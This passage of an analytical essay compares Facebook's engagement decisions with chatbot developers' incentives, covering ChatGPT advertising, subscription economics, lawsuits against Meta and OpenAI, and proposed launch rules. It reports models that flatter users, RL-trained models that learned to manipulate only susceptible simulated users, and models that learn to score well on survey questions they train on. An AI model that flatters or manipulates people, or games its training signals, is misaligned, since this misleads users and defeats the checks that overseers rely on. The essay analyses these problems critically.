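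**Weaker fixes.** According to a meeting summary, Zuckerberg asked for something "less restrictive than proposed." This is the closest parallel to his 80% cut to Sparing Sharing, though the summary doesn't give engagement as a reason. OpenAI also left part of a problem in place when it returned to a version that was itself sycophantic, as did xAI when it restricted images of real people only in some countries. These look more like hurried responses to public criticism than compromises between departments, and no outsider has measured how much protection was lost.

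Three senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, the same month the image editor became available to everyone on X. Their reasons are not public. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and warned about companion chatbots in 2020, later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". No one has shown that a specific safeguard at an AI developer failed because its supporters had left, as Common Ground did at Facebook after Cox's departure. By contrast, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that when he presented his team's work on vulnerable users in June 2025, colleagues sought him out to offer help, some of them because a friend or relative had been affected.

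## Where does the analogy fail?

AI developers have repeated some of Facebook's decisions, but a chatbot differs from a feed in how it produces what people see, whom it can harm and how it makes money. Some of these differences make Facebook's history a poor guide to chatbots. Others are smaller than they seem, and the difference in business model has shrunk since OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

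### A chatbot has no publishers

Facebook ranked posts that other people had written. Much of the harm its employees attributed to MSI depended on publishers and political parties learning what the ranking rewarded and posting more of it. A chatbot's replies come from the developer's own model, and ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025 was a result of how OpenAI had trained it.

This should make some of Facebook's problems easier to solve. Facebook had to find harmful posts among billions, and its classifiers missed most of them. A chatbot developer can change the answers everyone gets by retraining one model. This doesn't reduce any publisher's reach, so the fairness objection that weakened Sparing Sharing doesn't apply, although politicians can still accuse a chatbot of bias.

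A/B tests should also be more informative for chatbots than for Facebook. Chatbots have no publishers who respond to a change, so giving a new model to 1% of users comes closer to showing how it would affect all of them. A developer that measures users' dependence has a good chance of finding out whether an update increases it.

The best reply is that training does what publishers did on Facebook, which is to adapt content to the metric. BuzzFeed had to learn from experience that provocative content did well, whereas reinforcement learning adapts a model's replies without anyone deciding to write flattery. Those replies can also be targeted more precisely. A political party publishes the same attack for all its followers, while the models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users learned to manipulate only the susceptible ones.

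Chatbots may get outside suppliers too. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which clicking an ad starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. If such agents become common, many businesses will have a reason to learn which ways of talking keep customers in the conversation.

### Most of the harm is private

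Outsiders could study Facebook partly because much of the activity there was public. Fraxanet and colleagues, and Zaman and colleagues, could count clicks and posts without access to private messages. Facebook could also harm people who had never used it, as when a false story affected an election. A conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the developer, so if a model gave a million people slightly worse advice about their marriages, reporters would not find out by browsing.

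Developers may therefore face less outside pressure than Facebook did, at least until a case reaches the courts or the news. But they have better evidence, because they hold the whole conversation, whereas Facebook had to guess how an angry comment thread affected its readers. Outsiders can also send a chatbot any prompt they like, which is how Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models for sycophancy. Nobody could have tested Facebook's ranking so directly, but these chatbot tests are least informative about conversations that last for weeks, where the harm may be greatest.

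The distinction between private and public harm is not sharp. People who had talked to a sycophantic model about a quarrel were less willing to make amends, so the flattery also harmed the other person involved. Some of Facebook's harms were private, such as the social comparison among teenagers that Project Daisy was meant to reduce.

Someone whose chatbot gives bad advice has a reason to stop using it, whereas a Facebook user in Ohio had no personal reason to leave because of inflammatory posts in Ethiopia. This difference can limit the harm from chatbots only if users notice the advice is bad, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated the sycophantic answers as better.

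### Do chatbots moderate opinions?

Some researchers and commentators expect chatbots to calm politics. In their June 2026 commentary *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel describe a widely shared *Financial Times* article with evidence that language models favour mainstream science and scholarship, whereas social platforms reward outrage and fringe voices. They also accept that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories and shift partisan attitudes.

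William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, doubt that these benefits will last. Researchers designed the chatbots in those experiments to challenge people with evidence. Brady and Finkel argue that a company that depends on users' attention would do the opposite, because being challenged rarely keeps people coming back. They expect flattery to prolong sessions and make users surer of their political grievances. They answer the objection that a chatbot is not a social network by saying that the business model matters, not the technology.

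Brady and Finkel's point about deliberate design is a better reply to the conspiracy experiments than to the *Financial Times* evidence, which concerned language models in general. Developers already train such models partly on what users like, and the models apparently still lean towards expert views. Brady and Finkel also present no measurements of ChatGPT's political answers before and after the ads arrived. They tell the history more confidently than the evidence allows, since experiments on feed ranking have found little or no effect on polarisation.

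Still, a chatbot can both defer to experts and flatter its users. It may correctly explain that vaccines are safe, then agree with the user that her brother is a fool for doubting it. If so, misinformation is a smaller risk than it was on Facebook, and the larger risk is that people become too sure of themselves in disputes that no expert can settle.

### What an extra message is worth

Facebook sells advertising, so a longer visit usually gives it more chances to show ads. A chatbot developer pays for computing power for every answer, but a customer on a flat subscription pays the same however many messages she sends. A subscription business should therefore prefer short, useful conversations, all else being equal.

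Before ChatGPT had ads, it earned nothing from most of its users. Only about 4% of its weekly users, a reported 35 million out of 800 million, had a Plus or Pro subscription. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, and its estimated computing cost was more than $9 billion. That cost comes to about $11 per weekly user, although some of the computing was presumably for other purposes, such as training and business customers.

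Advertising changes how much a message earns or loses, by an amount that depends on the conversation. Suppose a message costs 0.2 cents to answer and each ad earns 2 cents. Both numbers are invented, as is the frequency of ads on everyday questions. The frequency for shopping comes from a test by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 25.94% of the 50,006 commercial prompts in the test brought up an ad.

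| 100 extra messages from | Ads shown | Ad revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subscriber without ads | 0 | 0 | 20 cents | −20 cents |
| A free user in emotional distress | 0 | 0 | 20 cents | −20 cents |
| A free user with everyday questions | 5 | 10 cents | 20 cents | −10 cents |
| A free user who is shopping | 26 | 52 cents | 20 cents | +32 cents |

With these numbers, an extra message pays for itself only if at least one message in ten carries an ad. The second row has no ads because OpenAI's *Ad policies* (November 2026 version) exclude conversations that reveal loneliness, grief, serious mental distress or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. If the company applies these rules properly, it earns nothing directly from the long emotional conversations that most worry researchers, and its direct incentive is to get people to shop.

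OpenAI treats ads as payment for messages. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. So far the payment is small. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar per user per year, or 8 cents a month, enough for about 40 messages at the invented cost. The average for people who see ads must be higher, since some users pay for plans without ads and others live in countries where OpenAI had not introduced them.

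### Why engagement can pay without ads

A subscriber who uses a chatbot more may also keep her subscription longer. Her expected value to the company is

value = (S − cn) / q

where S is the monthly price, c the cost of a message, n the number of messages a month and q the chance that she cancels in any month. Take the $8 price of ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, and leave aside the ads that it also carries. The other numbers are again invented. A customer who sends 300 messages a month at 0.2 cents each, with a 10% chance of cancelling, is worth (8 − 0.60) / 0.10 = $74. If a more engaging model doubles her messages and lowers the chance of cancelling to 8%, she is worth (8 − 1.20) / 0.08 = $85. The company loses 60 cents a month on the extra messages and still comes out ahead. It would break even if the chance of cancelling fell only to 9.2%.

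Expensive messages reverse the result. At 2 cents each, the same customer costs $6 a month before the change and $12 after it, so the company then loses $4 a month on her for as long as she stays. A developer in that position, like a gym, wants people to subscribe but not use the product much.

OpenAI has itself linked return visits to subscriptions, writing in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. That is a legitimate way to earn money, and it gives OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT useful. But the equation includes only the chance that a customer cancels, not the reason, so a customer who stays because the model flatters her is worth as much as one who stays because it solves her problems.

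### Ads in ChatGPT and Hitzig's prediction

In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) contrasts that remark with internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles:

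- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

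OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans. Zoë Hitzig, who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title of her *New York Times* essay as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

Hitzig does not object to ads themselves. In the essay, which DT Next republished, she expects the first ads to follow the principles but fears that later ones will not, because OpenAI is building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Her precedent predates MSI: Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then ended the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Facebook had made private information public through privacy changes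 it marketed as giving users more control. Hitzig thinks ChatGPT offers more to exploit, because people who thought it had no ulterior motive have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She adds that the principles may already be eroding, citing reports that OpenAI optimises for daily users.

She also argues that companies don't have to choose between ads and expensive subscriptions. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. If a company does run ads, a board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over how the company uses conversations for targeting. Or users could place their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests.

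Ten months later, the programme is much larger and its limits are looser:

- **Topics.** At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics". In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Sensitive personal conversations remained off limits. In August it also began to accept ads for legal services in the US.
- **Audience.** Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reports that by May, advertisers in the US could also reach people who had not logged in. By late October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.
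- **Data.** The Keyword reports that a privacy policy from 30 April disclosed that OpenAI shares some identifiers, such as cookie and device IDs, with marketing partners. Marketing cookies are on by default for free users.
- **Format.** The first ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test of picture ads that people see while ChatGPT generates an image for them.

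It is less clear that targeting has become more intrusive. In February, OpenAI was already using past chats to choose ads. On 31 August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the ads depended on the current conversation, not past chats or memories. OpenAI wrote the same day that it might also use "context from the user's broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings, which may explain the difference.

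Hitzig's prediction has therefore come true only in part. OpenAI moved the programme's limits within two months, and she had warned that it would always have a commercial reason to do so. But OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand the programme as its safeguards matured, and it has not withdrawn any of the five principles. None of these reports shows that an advertiser has influenced an answer. Ten months is a short test, though, because Facebook's promises took years to erode.

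### Developers that do without ads

Anthropic has refused to put ads in its assistant, Claude. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, it ran commercials that showed ads interrupting private conversations, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman replied that OpenAI would obviously never run ads in that way. The refusal was also marketing, and it costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI because, as Hitzig points out, Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and Anthropic has a completely different revenue strategy.

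A chatbot developer without ads still gains when subscribers stay longer. Selling to businesses differs more from Facebook's model, because the person who enjoys the chatbot's flattery is often not the one who pays. An employer wants the work done and has little reason to pay for conversations that make staff feel good. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on users' preferences improved little on tests of science and reasoning, so a developer whose customers pay for those abilities has a commercial reason not to train too heavily for users' approval.

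Selling to businesses does not entirely remove the incentive. Developers often charge companies by usage, so they can earn more when a model writes long answers or takes unnecessary steps. But those companies can see what they are charged and compare it with what another developer would charge, whereas Facebook did not charge users for the time they spent there.

Google and Meta already have large advertising businesses. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no current plans for ads in the Gemini assistant, and that a Google executive had disputed a report that advertisers were being told to expect them that year. By June, Brady and Finkel were writing that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Meta can profit from conversations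 with its assistant without showing ads in them, because it uses the conversations to target ads on its other services. An extra message about a planned holiday can earn Meta money later on Instagram. Of the companies discussed here, Meta has kept the most of Facebook's incentives.

### Leaving is easier

Facebook users who disliked their feeds in 2018 still had a strong reason to stay, because their friends were there. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can ask another the same question. Saved memories, old conversations and attachment to a particular model make switching harder, but users don't have to persuade their families to move with them.

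When some Facebook users comment less, their friends have less reason to visit, so a small loss of engagement can grow. This may be one reason why managers feared any fall in meaningful social interactions (MSI), the company's engagement metric. A chatbot remains just as useful to everyone else when one person stops using it, so a developer that loses a few users to a safety measure does not risk the same chain reaction.

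Competition can restrain a company for a while. The "code red" that delayed OpenAI's ads began on 2 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, and OpenAI announced the ads about six weeks later. Anthropic's commercials show that a rival can also compete by promising restraint, at least on something as visible as ads.

But users who can leave easily will punish any version they dislike, whether it is bad for them or just too cautious. OpenAI responded to complaints about flattery in April 2025 by backing down, and did the same with complaints about coldness that August. People notice refusals and a cold tone at once but are less likely to notice well-judged flattery. Competition may therefore make a developer less willing than Facebook was to accept a small drop in usage.

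### Stated aims and what outsiders can check

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people finished what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked." It introduced break reminders for long sessions the same day. But a promise about time spent does not cover return visits, which OpenAI said it also tracks.

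Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document from January 2026 that the company uses in training, goes further on paper. It tells the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about them is. But these instructions are for the model, and outsiders can't see which usage metrics Anthropic's managers look at when they choose between two versions of the model.

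| Statement | What outsiders can test | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Whether ChatGPT suggests breaks or prolongs conversations | Training rewards, launch criteria and the weight of return visits |
| Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers | Whether accounts with and without ads get different answers about the same products | Whether advertising revenue counts when OpenAI chooses a model |
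| OpenAI keeps ads out of sensitive conversations | Whether ads appear in staged conversations | How often the safeguards fail in real ones |
| Anthropic does not want Claude to increase engagement or reliance | How Claude treats test users who seem dependent or want flattery | Which measures of use decide a release |
| Claude has no ads | Everything that matters today | Whether the policy will last |

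ChatGPT's answers are the hardest case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that separate software chooses the ads. This software turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to nominate candidates. If it fails, ChatGPT still answers on time. This separation makes it harder for one advertiser to change one answer, but it would not stop OpenAI from releasing a model whose users see or click more ads, because OpenAI makes that choice before any conversation begins. Brady and Finkel similarly say that OpenAI's reassurance addresses the wrong question.

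Outsiders can test how often ChatGPT shows ads, but they can't check OpenAI's claims about how ads affect trust. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the commercial prompts it classed as healthcare. These were shopping queries about health, not people confiding an illness, so the ads don't necessarily breach OpenAI's rules, and Search Engine Journal warns against reading the figure as a failure of the safeguards. OpenAI says that ads have had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it hasn't published the measures. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* describes the company's privacy claims as stated principles, not audited facts.

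### Which differences matter most

The precedent is weakest because chatbots have no publishers. The strongest accusation against Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) ranking change was that it changed what parties and publishers wrote for everyone, and chatbots have no close equivalent. The claim that chatbots will damage politics in the way Facebook's critics describe therefore needs separate evidence. But this difference does little to weaken what Facebook's history suggests about management, because a company can reject a fix that reduces engagement regardless of who wrote the content.

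The harm from chatbots happens in private, which makes Facebook a poor guide to what will go wrong and who will notice. Outsiders may take longer to find out, but developers have less excuse for not knowing, since they can examine conversations and run informative experiments if they choose to.

The difference in revenue matters more for some companies than for others. It is large for a developer that sells mainly to businesses, moderate for one with flat subscriptions and messages that are expensive to serve, and almost absent for Meta. For ChatGPT, it shrank when ads arrived in February 2026, though they still bring in little per user.

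The evidence that chatbots favour expert views weakens the analogy less, because it describes how models behave now, while Facebook's history is mainly a warning about how incentives change a product over time. Easier switching weakens the analogy least. It helps users leave a model they can tell is bad, but it also makes them more likely to leave over a safeguard they dislike, and Facebook turned down fixes under less competitive pressure than OpenAI says it faces.

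## What could make AI developers decide differently?

A developer that fears losing users to competitors may still accept a safeguard that lowers use if refusing would hurt its business more, or if competitors have to accept the same safeguard. In 2026, state attorneys general tried to create both conditions for Meta.

### The New Mexico verdict and order

In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms, breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, Meta owed $375 million. The state then asked a judge to order changes to the platforms. *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the state wanted recommendations for minors to optimise for "integrity" instead of engagement. Meta replied that it might have to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from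 the state.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers factory pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for young people's mental health treatment. Meta must also limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide like counts from them by default. He also told Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. The internal messages that the state had filed in the lawsuit were about such conversations.

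Judge Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers, but he did not order it to change its ranking. He thought the state's request was too vague and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He was also reluctant to restrict infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations at Meta alone, because its rivals use them too and were not part of the case. He thus accepted a version of the argument managers make inside companies, that one firm can't give up engagement by itself.

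PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order is also limited to protecting children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the features, and that Meta said it would appeal. The two awards came to $942 million, compared with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

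A much larger award followed on 21 October, when another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the state had argued Meta would change only if its share price fell. The shares rose 2% after the announcement, though one day's trading is poor evidence because Meta plans to appeal and was about to report its quarterly earnings. This kind of law punishes false statements, so a company can avoid the penalty either by making its product match its promises or by promising less.

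### A settlement that depends on rivals

On 26 August Meta settled with 51 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the number at 52. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, a federal judge signed the agreement the same day, and it gave Meta six months to change its products and ten years to pay. Some terms tighten if Meta's competitors accept similar ones. The limits in the table come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

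| Term | At first | If competitors accept similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block for under-18s, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Meta's total payment | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

This clause addresses the fear of losing users to competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a time limit cuts teenagers' use of an app by 20%. If only one app has the limit, some teenagers also move to a rival for good, and the app loses another 15%. If every app has it, there is no unrestricted rival to move to, so the loss stays at 20%. A company willing to give up 25% of teenage use would accept the limit if its rivals did too, but not alone. Meta (2026) made the same argument when it wrote that "we cannot do it alone" and called on TikTok and YouTube to join.

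The clause does not itself bind Meta's rivals, but they can become bound through their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. According to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, YouTube and TikTok would also have to make matching payments before Meta owes the last $5.3 billion. Both companies therefore have good reasons to stay out, since they would save the money and might attract some of Meta's teenage users. The attorneys general have a strong reason to pursue them, because success would bring the states money from both Meta and its rivals. New laws may be the hardest route. Critics cited in the American Enterprise Institute's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* doubt that some of the changes would survive a First Amendment challenge if a statute required them.

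Nobody has made a comparable agreement with chatbot developers. Such an agreement might matter more for chatbots, because people can switch between them more easily than they can leave a social network. The Meta settlement also shows how hard it is to define competitors. Its industry-wide condition can lapse if a new, functionally similar app attracts at least 5 million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four months. A companion chatbot could take that much of teenagers' time without being similar enough to count.

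Under these terms, Meta can still rank teenagers' feeds by engagement unless the teenagers choose otherwise. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, objects that young people and their parents have to opt into safer designs. It cites internal Meta figures showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted certain safety tools and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. Similarly, in Project Daisy, almost nobody hid like counts when they had to opt in.

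The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine* calculates that $17 billion over ten years costs Meta about ten days' profit a year. The structure of the payment may matter more than its size. Meta owes the guaranteed part whatever it decides about its next product, so that money doesn't make the next refusal more expensive. The time limits and the prospect of another lawsuit do affect future decisions.

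Meta must also give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal communications. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The attorneys general may therefore learn whether the safeguards work without parents finding out.

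In New Mexico, Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not said what the monitor should measure or what level of harm would be acceptable. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the multistate agreement.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, above all to children. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

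The public evidence supports part of this. OpenAI released HH, the flattering update of April 2025, after it did well on return visits and despite doubts from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. It is harder to show that the company wanted people to become dependent. OpenAI withdrew HH within days. It says that new training signals accidentally weakened its protection against sycophancy, and that it does not optimise for time spent.

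In an earlier case, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Biedscheid criticized a similar argument from Meta. He wrote that the company had expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers and others did not use its chatbots as instructed, when such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". His ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but they will face the same question of whether such misuse was foreseeable.

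### Immunity and chatbot laws

Section 230 protects a company from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". A chatbot's reply fits that description poorly compared with a Facebook post, because the developer's own model wrote the reply. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that the law would not protect text an AI generates, but his remark was not a ruling. A developer has a better claim to immunity when its chatbot quotes or closely summarises another website.

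States can also avoid the problem by suing over design. Biedscheid allowed New Mexico's case because it concerned the effects of Meta's features, not what users had posted. A state could make the same argument in a lawsuit over how OpenAI chose between two versions of ChatGPT. Courts may be able to require more of a chatbot developer than of Facebook, since Biedscheid left the ranking alone partly because it determines how other people's posts appear.

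The First Amendment may be a greater obstacle. In a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. That let the case continue but didn't settle whether the Constitution protects that output.

Two states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, a companion chatbot must remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. California requires such reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. It also requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors. People injured by a violation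 of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. Neither law prevents a company from training a companion on predicted engagement or from releasing whichever version people talk to most.

### What outsiders can find out

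Much of the evidence against Meta came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. In New Mexico, the court heard about an internal report from 2018 that described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". A presentation from May 2020 had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Another, from June 2023, included the statement that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." Like Haugen's documents, these show that employees knew how safety and use could conflict.

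Discovery is slow, however. Witnesses discussed the 2018 report in court eight years after employees wrote it, and a chatbot developer may replace its model many times in that period. Opposing lawyers also choose which documents to present. A settlement can end the process early. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, points out that Meta's settlement meant Zuckerberg would not face cross-examination in the multistate trial.

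A company whose research ends up in court also has a reason to do less of it. If a developer never surveys users about whether they have become dependent, it has no damaging results to hand over. Courts and legislators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to measure particular harms.

Companies decide what to include in the research they publish. *CharacterFlywheel* gives more detail than any lawsuit has on how Meta tuned its AI characters for engagement, but it reports no results on user dependence.

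Employees can reveal decisions much sooner. Most of what is known about HH comes from people who spoke to reporters within months. Haugen took her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which deals with what companies tell investors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff at the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Slow harm to many separate users would not normally qualify. An employee who reported that managers had released a flattering model to bring people back would probably have to rely on more general protections for reporting illegal conduct.

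OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, which became public on 1 October 2026, may make others more cautious. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and shown a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with the investigation or with METR, the outside organisation it had asked to audit the incident.

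Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says the company had given Wang access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

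Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. AI developers have legitimate secrets, and an employee can break the rules with good intentions. The dispute was about auditing and monitoring advanced models, so it is not evidence that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell what is still allowed. If Korbak and colleagues are right that remaining staff are afraid to speak, the next disagreement over a launch could take longer to become public, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators.

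### Rules a developer could adopt

Facebook's failures suggest several internal rules, the first of which is to keep holdouts for long enough. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent party audit them. Narayanan, a member of the group, testified in New Mexico that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube suggest that longer experiments matter most for changes to the quality of content.

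Their proposal concerns feeds, and a chatbot developer could not simply copy it. People kept on a year-old model would miss improvements in its abilities, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effects of those improvements with the effects of changes in tone. The developer could instead train two versions of each new model, one with a reward based on thumbs-up clicks and one without, and give the same group of people the version without it for a year. This would require extra training and computing, but it would isolate the effect of the reward.

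Large developers have enough users to detect harms that academic trials miss. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that makes 2% of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation, which moves the average by only 0.01. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people, which comes to about 157,000 here. If 5% of people answer a survey, the developer has to ask about 3.1 million in each group. That is impossible for a university, but it is about 0.3% of a billion users.

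Measuring a harm has little effect if nobody has to act on the result. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. This is the right kind of rule, because it would have applied to HH. But staff still have to judge how bad a problem must be to block a launch, and OpenAI has not published a list of launches it has blocked.

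A stricter rule would put the burden of proof on the new version. The company would choose a measure of harm and the largest increase it will tolerate, m, before the test. It would then release the version only if

estimated increase + 1.96 × standard error < m

Suppose m is 1 point on a 100-point scale of dependence. A new version raises the score by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The left side is 1.28, so the company cannot release the version yet. If it tests four times as many people and gets the same estimate, the standard error falls to 0.25, the left side falls to 0.79 and the launch can go ahead. A poor measurement of harm made a growth change easier to approve under Facebook's approach, but under this rule it delays the launch, which gives the product team a reason to pay for a better measurement.

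Medical researchers use tests of this kind to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. No published evidence shows how well such a rule works for chatbots. It would delay some harmless improvements, and choosing m requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from statistics. An average can also hide severe harm to a few people, so the company would need separate limits for vulnerable groups.

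Developers could also train models on surveys about what people value, not only on clicks. Views of misinformation fell when Facebook tried this for political posts in 2020. The evidence for chatbots is mixed. People often rate flattering answers as better, so surveying them right after an answer may reproduce the problem. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the people who preferred the sycophantic model were no more likely to call its advice the most useful. A question about usefulness, asked a week later, might therefore reward something different from a thumbs-up. Developers should keep some survey questions out of training, because a model can learn to score well on any question it trains on, and the answers are then no longer an independent check.

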